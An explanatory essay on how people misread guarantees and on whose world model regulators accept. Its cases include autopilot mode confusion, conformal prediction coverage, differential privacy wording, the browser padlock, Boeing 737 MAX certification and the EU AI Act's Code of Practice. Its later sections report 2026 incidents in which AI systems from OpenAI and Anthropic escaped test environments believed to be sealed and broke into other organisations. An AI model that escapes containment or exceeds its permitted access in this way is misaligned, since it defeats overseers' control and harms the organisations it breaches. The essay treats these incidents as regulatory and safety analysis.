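People can form false beliefs from a true guarantee, as the warehouse manager did after hearing "never hits people" without the condition about dry floors. Even a user who hears every condition can misunderstand a guarantee, for instance by taking an average as a promise about their own case.

### The designer's model, the operator's model and the machine

Donald Norman's *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) distinguishes the designer's model of a product from the user's. The designer and the user rarely meet, so the user has to work out how the product behaves from the product itself, its displays and its instructions. Nancy Leveson's work on system safety distinguishes both models from the actual system, which may match neither because machines vary, wear out and get modified.

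Suppose a year of use reduces the warehouse vehicle's braking deceleration from 4 m/s² to 3 m/s². The designer's model still uses 4 m/s², and an operator who has watched the vehicle stop in time every day believes that it always will. The vehicle now needs about 4.7 m to stop on a dry floor, so it can't stop in time for a person who appears 4 m ahead, although the designer's model and the operator's belief both imply that it can.

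Aviation researchers call it an *automation surprise* when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses one from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. The autopilot's pitch mode controlled how the aircraft climbed, and a separate setting, altitude capture, made it level off at a chosen height. With capture armed, a pilot could change the climb rate without affecting where the climb would end.

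But this stopped being true near the chosen height, where the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off pitch mode. It also disarmed capture, because the new mode would level the aircraft off. If the pilot then chose a climbing mode, the aircraft left the levelling-off mode but capture stayed disarmed, so the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at the chosen height.

One captain had set 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, and a tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," said the captain, who levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Capture had armed, but the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign that the aircraft would no longer level off at 5,000 feet on its own was a small display window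 that changed from "ALT" to blank.

### Searching for surprises with a model checker

Rushby wrote down both the autopilot and a plausible version of the pilot's beliefs as state machines, meaning lists of states and of the events that change them. The autopilot's state consisted of the pitch mode and whether capture was armed. The pilot's consisted of a single yes or no, "the aircraft will level off", which changes to yes when the pilot arms capture and back to no when the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels. The two agree if

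pilot expects to level off = (capture armed, or pitch mode is levelling off).

A program called Murφ then tried every sequence of events the descriptions allow. In 0.24 seconds it found the one that had surprised the captain.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture | Climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen height | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
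| Pilot selects a climb rate | Climbing | No | No | Yes |

The pilot's model leaves out the levelling-off mode, and this omission is harmless until the last event. A user's model can therefore be much simpler than the machine, as long as it correctly predicts what the user's own actions will do.

Leveson and a colleague had already analysed the incident by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the chosen height. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found a new surprise, in which a pilot who paused the climb with the "altitude hold" button would cancel capture without expecting to. After he corrected this, Murφ found another, in which a pilot who pressed the capture button during levelling off would believe capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the button inactive during levelling off, and the two descriptions agreed in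 all seven reachable states.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment. A light that showed whether capture was armed solved this, provided the pilot checked it before every action.

These remedies worked in the model, but Rushby didn't know how accurately his description matched the real autopilots, and he didn't test the new design on pilots. The method also needs a credible account of what users believe. Pilots' mental models can't be read directly, so Rushby suggests deriving one from training materials or from human factors specialists. If a plausible belief leads to a surprise, the designer has something to fix even if only some pilots hold that belief. Finding no surprises is weaker evidence, because the result covers only pilots whose beliefs match the ones modeled.

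Rushby suggests comparing the instruction manual itself with the system, which could reveal an omission like the one in the Boeing 737 MAX manuals. Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied the general approach to cars in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their conditions for keeping the driver informed of the system's state.

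A general-purpose AI system has no short list of modes, and its users may believe almost anything about it, so a complete comparison of their beliefs with the system's behavior isn't feasible. We can still check specific beliefs. For example, someone who runs a shield without looking at its model might believe that a risk threshold of 0.05 limits harm to 5% of runs, and a model checker could show that it doesn't.

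### An average read as a promise to one person

Many AI classifiers give a single best answer. *Conformal prediction* turns this into a set of answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A clinic might use it with an AI tool that identifies skin conditions from photographs, so that the doctor sees "eczema or psoriasis" when the tool can't distinguish between them.

To calibrate the tool, the clinic takes, for example, 99 photographs with known diagnoses that were not used in training. It scores each photograph by how badly the true diagnosis fits the tool's prediction, then uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100,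 so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds however poor the tool is, although a poor tool will give large sets.

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 800 are adults, whose sets are right 97.5% of the time, and 200 are children, whose sets are right 60% of the time. The overall rate is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%,

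so the guarantee holds. But the sets miss the true diagnosis for 20 adults and 80 children. A doctor who tells a child's parents that the list is 90% certain to contain the answer has turned a true statement about the clinic into a false one about the child.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, write the two readings as

average: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

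individual: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

where X is what the clinic knows about a patient, Y is the true outcome, C(X) is the predicted set or range, and α is the permitted error rate.

Patients want the individual version, but earlier work had shown that no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the population. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Unless one assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, the new patient's outcome could be anything. For a numerical outcome such as a change in blood pressure, a method that provided the individual version without such assumptions would therefore have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

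Barber and colleagues therefore studied coverage for groups instead of individuals. Suppose the clinic wants 90% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least a fifth of its patients. It could raise the overall coverage to 98%. Even if all the errors fell on one such group, that group's error rate would be at most 2% divided by 20%, or 10%. This is safe but makes the lists longer for everybody. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. The clinic can do better if it names the groups in advance, for example by calibrating separately for adults and children, but this needs enough data on each group.

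The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn, whereas a real clinic may calibrate only once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. With only 10 calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that theory predicts. With 10 images, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores, so coverage is below 85% if all 10 fall in the lowest 85% of scores in the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20. The shortfall disappeared with 200 calibration images.

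### Specialists make the same mistake

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some applied papers describe conformal prediction sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. Introductions to the method can encourage this reading. For example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a set containing two diseases means the patient has one or the other "with 95% probability".

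Researchers have long misread confidence intervals in a similar way, by applying a long-run success rate to a single interval. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology to judge six incorrect statements about such intervals. The researchers accepted more than three on average, and did not clearly do better than students who had never attended a statistics lecture (Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers, 2018). Critics reply that some of the statements are defensible, so the error may be less common than the score suggests.

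Kladny and colleagues call for reporting standards that would tell clinicians and regulators what a coverage guarantee means in practice, but they didn't test any wording. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides free software that estimates how far a predictor falls short of individual coverage, so a hospital could also ask a vendor for that figure along with the average coverage.

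### When a fairer guarantee had less fair results

Calibrating separately for each group brings the guarantee closer to what people think it means. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also leads to fairer decisions. The study recruited 600 people for three tasks: judging someone's occupation from a photograph, judging it from a short biography, and recognising emotion in a voice recording. Some participants worked without help, while others saw a prediction set and its stated coverage of about 90%.

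In the photograph task, the coverage of ordinary sets differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between age groups. Separate calibration reduced the gap to 2.6 points, but it did so by giving longer lists for the groups on which the AI system did worse, and a long list is less help to someone who has to pick one answer. Ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for those of older people. Separately calibrated sets raised the odds by 37% for younger people but lowered them by 9% for older people.

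The fall for older people was not statistically significant, and neither were several other results for single groups. But the gap between the groups that benefited most and least grew in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the lists the same length for every group instead, because how well people did was more closely related to list length than to coverage.

The experiment shows that a guarantee can become more accurate for each group while the decisions people base on it become more unequal. It measured how accurately people answered, so it doesn't show what they thought "90%" meant.

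### A technical term read in its everyday sense

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on what published data can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let A be the procedure that produces the published result. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

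With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result with a 10% chance of appearing without your record has at most about an 11% chance with it. Organisations achieve this by adding random noise, so anyone who sees the result learns little about whether your record was included.

Whether the limit also protects you from hackers depends on where the noise is added. In the *central* version, the organisation stores the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the *local* version, your device alters your data before sending it, so the organisation never has the true record. Published charts are safe in both. In a typical central system, however, the organisation's analysts, a hacker, the police with a court order, or a partner organisation that receives the data could see your real record.

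Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, studied what people expect from differential privacy. They collected 76 descriptions from companies, news outlets and academic work, most of which didn't indicate which version they were about, and condensed them into six short ones. They then ran two online surveys in the United States about sharing salary details or medical records.

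The first survey asked 1,216 people which disclosures mattered to them. About 60% cared about the data reaching other organisations, and 52% about it reaching hackers. Only 41% cared about published charts, the one kind of disclosure that both versions prevent.

In the second survey, 1,208 people saw one of the six descriptions or none, then judged whether each disclosure could happen. One description said that "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", which is reasonable as a technical claim about how much the published results add to a person's risk. But people who read that description had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers couldn't get their data, compared with people who read no description. If 20% of people believed this without a description, about 39% would believe it after reading this one. Readers also had nearly twice the odds of believing that the police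 couldn't get the data. Both beliefs are correct for a local system but false for a typical central one.

People were right about roughly half of the disclosures for central systems and fewer than half for local ones, so they also underestimated the protection of local systems. None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data, so a false belief doesn't always change a decision. It could still matter to some people. In the first survey, the odds of sharing among people who worried about hackers were about three times as high when they were told there was no such risk as when they were told the risk was high.

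### Labels that list what a guarantee covers

Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, tested better descriptions by interviewing 24 people about metaphors, diagrams and labels styled like food nutrition tables. The diagrams confused people so much that the researchers dropped them. Each row of the labels named someone who might want the data, such as a hacker or an employee, and stated whether that person could see it.

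In a survey of 698 people, every explanation that included a label led to about one more correct answer out of five than the best text from earlier research. Text-only explanations brought no significant improvement, though one that combined a metaphor with a short account of how the method works made people feel they understood better. Across the survey, how well people thought they understood was almost unrelated to how well they did. A developer who asks customers whether a guarantee is clear will therefore learn little about whether they understand it.

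The labels had an advantage in this test because they listed the disclosures the questions asked about. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it may not be a problem if those are the facts people need. The labels also present protection as all or nothing, although it depends on ε. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains the amount of protection in terms of how far a well-informed adversary's beliefs about a person could change.

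A similar label for the warehouse vehicle might look like this:

| Situation | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|
| A person stands still 4 m ahead on a dry floor | Yes, the vehicle stops in time |
| A person stands still 4 m ahead on a wet floor | No, the vehicle can hit them at about 2.8 m/s |
| A person 4 m ahead walks towards the vehicle | No |
| Hard braking throws a crate off the vehicle | No |

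The manager could act on this without knowing anything about braking rates. But a label can list only the situations its writer thought of.

### A narrow mark read as general approval

Many people see only a mark or a short rating, never a description of the guarantee. The padlock in a web browser is a well-studied example. It means that the connection to the website is encrypted, so others can't read or alter the data on its way. A fraudulent shop can have a padlock too, so it doesn't show that the website is honest.

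von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 users of Google's Chrome browser. Only 11% thought that the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. The survey also showed people a page from an unfamiliar online shop. Among those who saw the padlock there, 89% of the people who mentioned it said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 63% of those who didn't.

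The Google researchers also tried replacing the padlock with a neutral icon and removing it. The share of people who would continue fell from 74% to 53% with the neutral icon and to 50% with none. This shows that the padlock had influenced people, but not that they became better at judging websites, because the shop in the survey was legitimate and declining to continue was also a mistake. A fuller test would include a fraudulent shop and check whether people became better at telling the two apart.

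More detail didn't necessarily make people more careful. When the researchers showed a panel saying that the connection was secure, people became more willing to buy, although a secure connection is no evidence that a shop is honest. Google nevertheless replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon in September 2023. RTÉ reports that Google hoped to end the misunderstanding.

A developer's rating of an AI system could mislead people in the same way. When Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low", a customer might conclude that the system gives reliable medical advice or won't delete their files. The padlock survey and the experiments on privacy and prediction sets didn't test a rating like this, so we can't tell from them how many customers would make that mistake. A developer could find out by adapting Smart and colleagues' survey to show people the rating and ask which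 of several kinds of harm they think it covers.

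## Which model regulators accept

People who can't check a guarantee themselves often rely on a regulator's approval, but the regulator also needs a world model to judge the product. It can accept the developer's model, prescribe a standard one for everybody, or require one from someone independent. Most regulators mix these approaches. When the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it supplied the model of the pilot and largely accepted Boeing's model of the aircraft, and both models had serious gaps.

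### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A false reading from a single sensor could make MCAS do this when it wasn't needed. That happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

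The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had considered the danger of unwanted MCAS movement and rated it "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. As a rule of thumb in airliner certification, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion.

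Boeing's rating depended on the assumptions that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away any extra force on the control column, and follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing told the NTSB that it makes these assumptions for all its aircraft. The assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and with the FAA's guide to flight testing, according to which high control forces won't last because the pilot will act at once.

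"Immediately" meant within about four seconds, according to the US House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020. The committee also reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

The rating makes sense only if crews very rarely mishandle an unwanted activation. Suppose an activation happens once in 100,000 hours and becomes catastrophic only if the crew mishandles it. To keep catastrophes below one in a billion hours, crews must mishandle fewer than one activation in 10,000. By the 3/N rule, establishing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 simulator sessions without a mishandled activation.

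### Symptoms that the simulator left out

Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate a cause for the movement. The pilots saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn, and felt the control column get heavier. These are the symptoms of a stabiliser problem, for which pilots have a standard procedure.

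A faulty sensor also causes other symptoms. When Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the sensor on the captain's side read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered with the trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

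On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had coped with the same fault by switching off the electric trim. The standard procedure could therefore work, but that crew also went through several activations before using it. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the later accident in Ethiopia, responded differently from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. Neither Boeing's analysis nor its simulator tests had examined how several simultaneous warnings would affect which procedure pilots chose. Announcing the findings, the NTSB's chairman stressed that the report was about the assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

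Correcting the pilots' information also failed to prevent a second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to include the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches that turn off the electric trim, and the flight data suggest that they used them after two MCAS activations. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS then activated once more.

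### A stronger MCAS with the same rating

Boeing designed the first version of MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the change in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating at "major".

The change made the pilots' response time much more important, although nobody had changed the wording of the assumption about it. If a movement of 2.5 degrees takes 10 seconds, the stabiliser moves at 0.25 degrees a second. At that rate, a movement of 0.6 degrees ends after 2.4 seconds, before a pilot who needs four seconds has responded, so a slower response would make little difference to a single activation. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, a pilot who responds in four seconds stops the movement at 1 degree, while one who takes 10 seconds lets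 it reach the full 2.5. A degree has more effect at high speed, so the versions aren't directly comparable.

In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed, unaware that MCAS now worked at low speeds. Boeing's model of the aircraft therefore included a system that the regulator understood poorly and most pilots had never heard of.

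The FAA later invited NASA and other countries' aviation authorities to examine the certification. Their panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess the certification work Boeing proposed for it. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing had not briefed the regulators adequately.

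The NTSB wanted the FAA to require manufacturers of all airliners, not only the MAX, to consider every warning that could accompany a fault. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots. According to a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. Manufacturers could still assume that pilots would respond correctly.

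In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to write new rules for companies that modify an existing airliner. The rules must require these companies to consider realistic pilot response times in their safety assessments, though someone still has to decide what is realistic. Companies must also update the assessment after each further significant change and give the FAA the assumptions behind it. These requirements quite directly address the four-second assumption, the 2016 extension and the FAA's ignorance of that extension.

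Boeing also changed the aircraft so that its safety depends less on the pilots and doesn't require them to respond within four seconds. Proving that nearly all crews respond that quickly would have been far harder. The safety issues the FAA (2021) reviewed include MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated nose-down commands. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose is too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it by pulling on the column.

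### How the EU AI Act defines the user

The FAA's guidance described a pilot, but the European Union's AI Act applies to too many kinds of product to describe each user. It requires the *provider*, the company that puts an AI system on the market, to supply most of the description. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider sets this out in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and any sales materials and statements.

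If the warehouse vehicle counted as a high-risk AI system, the developer could therefore write "dry floors only" in the instructions to limit its intended purpose. But a salesperson's promise to the manager that it "never hits people" would also help define that purpose, and the Act would make the provider responsible for both statements.

The provider also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Driving on a wet floor would probably qualify, because pipes leak and managers leave aisles open. The definition is nearly circular because it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. The provider first judges what is foreseeable, and a regulator or court may disagree later, perhaps after an accident.

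The Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions. This turns part of the developer's world model into a legal duty for the user, who must keep the vehicle off wet floors. The duty gives the manager a strong reason to read the instructions, but the vehicle may still be driven on a wet floor. A safety proof that assumes the manager follows the instructions would need evidence that managers do so. No such evidence exists yet for the Act, because its duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect.

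The approach is harder to apply to an AI system with no particular purpose. Suppose an employer uses a general office assistant to screen job applicants, even though the assistant's terms forbid it. This is a high-risk use. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance quoted in CEE Legal Matters, thinks the assistant's maker could argue that it had not designed the product for this purpose. The argument would fail if the maker's own documents mentioned such a use. By changing the assistant's purpose, the employer can become its provider in law. The employer would then have to assess the risks of a system that it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.

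### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI, with stricter duties for the most powerful systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these are currently systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how. The Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't prove that a company has complied with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

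The Code prescribes part of the world model and leaves the rest to the developer. Every developer must consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It must also look for other risks and write scenarios for each risk, but it decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It may express its risk estimates in words, such as "moderate".

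Developers also set their own limits for acceptable risk, although CSET notes that they must fix the criteria in advance. They must then leave a safety margin for what they might have got wrong. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50 points on a test of cyberattack skills, and its AI system scores 42. If better prompting later revealed up to 6 points of ability that earlier tests had missed, and new tools could add another 5, the developer should plan for a score of 53, which is above the limit, and add safeguards before release. The Code lists the kinds of uncertainty that the margin must cover but doesn't specify its size.

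Before release, the developer sends a report justifying its conclusion to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. (The Code calls this a Model Report, where "model" means the AI itself.) The report must explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the AI system and build it into other products. It must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold", which amounts to listing the assumptions the justification depends on. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, even when they involve only a similar AI system from another company.

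If Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had followed this format, readers could have expected it to include the missing assumption about other AI developers' use of Claude. The AI Office also gets the full text, except for anything national security law protects, while the public gets at most a summary. The office therefore wouldn't have to guess at redactions, as public readers did in November 2026. But the list can include only conditions that the developer foresaw. Boeing's engineers, for example, would probably not have listed several warnings sounding at once.

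A developer can skip some of this work if its AI system is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. It then doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, publish a summary of the report, or update the AI Office every six months. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it can also skip independent evaluation before release, and similarity depends partly on benchmark results. The developer has to justify its claim in the report.

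Without such a rule, companies would have to repeat expensive tests for every minor update. The risk is that two AI systems can get the same score for different reasons, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 did in AISI's scenarios. Any mistake in the first assessment also carries over to every system that relies on it.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

In autumn 2026 lawyers disagreed about whether these rules applied to the tests in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations. The Act's main duties begin when a company places an AI system on the market. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the legal definition excludes AI used for research, development or prototyping before then. A legal commentary on a Chinese news site, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap because the AI systems that escaped were in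 internal testing. Kwon and Casper (2026) had warned in January that unclear scope could leave internal systems unregulated.

Other readings bring at least some internal AI under the Act. The law firm Weil says that purely internal use is generally exempt, but only if the AI isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. A break-in that exposed personal data might rule out the exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume the Act excludes AI they never release. Whether the Act covers internal AI matters for the OpenAI case, where an internal research system had the broadest confirmed role. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, set out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, along with the objections, and found the exception for scientific research especially complicated.

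The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing before release unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Whether the Anthropic tests qualify depends on whose world model one uses. The companies believed the test environment was sealed, in which case the exemption would apply. It was actually connected to the internet, so the exemption may not apply. However, the Act defines real-world testing partly by its aim of gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended to do that. On this reading, a company could keep the exemption because it wrongly believed its test was sealed.

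Reporting duties are also uncertain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its incident but that similar ones in future may not be reportable. The Code's reporting duties are broader than the Act's, since its signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout an AI system's life, including during development. They must submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their AI system was involved.

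The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that in its first requests to leading developers, the office asked about security, including whether AI systems run in environments they can't break out of, and about outside evaluation.

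The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg reported that it could do so that month or in January, and that fines could reach 3% of annual sales (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission adopts that argument and the courts accept it, developers will have to defend their assumptions about test environments to a regulator, as they already do for products.

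### Comparing the three options

A regulator might accept the developer's model because nobody else knows the product as well. The developer can also revise its model whenever the product changes, while a standard may take years to catch up, which matters for AI systems that change every few months. But the developer benefits from approval, and a regulator that doesn't understand the model can't tell whether it is good. The FAA was in this position with MCAS. Products are also hard to compare when each developer has chosen its own scenarios and limits.

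A standard model makes results comparable and makes clear what an approval means. Experts can scrutinise it more closely than a separate model for each product, and small companies don't have to write their own. But an error in it affects every product at once. Boeing used the FAA's assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft, and the NTSB worried that other manufacturers had done the same. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to warn foreign regulators, because they often align their rules with American ones.

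Suppose ten developers write separate models, and each has a 5% chance of missing a serious hazard. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them misses it, but almost no chance that all ten do. Now suppose they share a standard model, and closer scrutiny has reduced the chance of missing the hazard to 2%. The expected number of flawed approvals falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but there is now a 2% chance that all ten products are unsafe in the same way, with no safe alternative to switch to. The mistake is also harder to notice, because a reviewer can no longer compare separate models and see that nine developers list a hazard and the tenth doesn't.

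An independent model can reveal what the developer left out, and experts tend to favour outside checks. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would effectively reduce that risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

But independent models are expensive, and regulators may lack the staff. When the AI Office gained the power to run its own evaluations, The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people. An outside modeller also needs information that only the developer has. An independent analyst who followed the FAA's guidance would also have assumed that pilots respond immediately.

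A regulator can use different options for different parts of the model. It can prescribe a minimum set of scenarios, let the developer add the details of its product, and pay for independent work only on the assumptions that would invalidate the guarantee if they were wrong. For the MAX, that could have meant putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the warnings it causes. For the cybersecurity tests, someone from outside both companies could have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment before Claude did. Neither check needs a complete second model, but somebody has to recognise beforehand that the guarantee depends on the assumption. The AI Office can start with the Code's list of conditions, and people who do the work, such as pilots and network engineers, could tell it what is missing.
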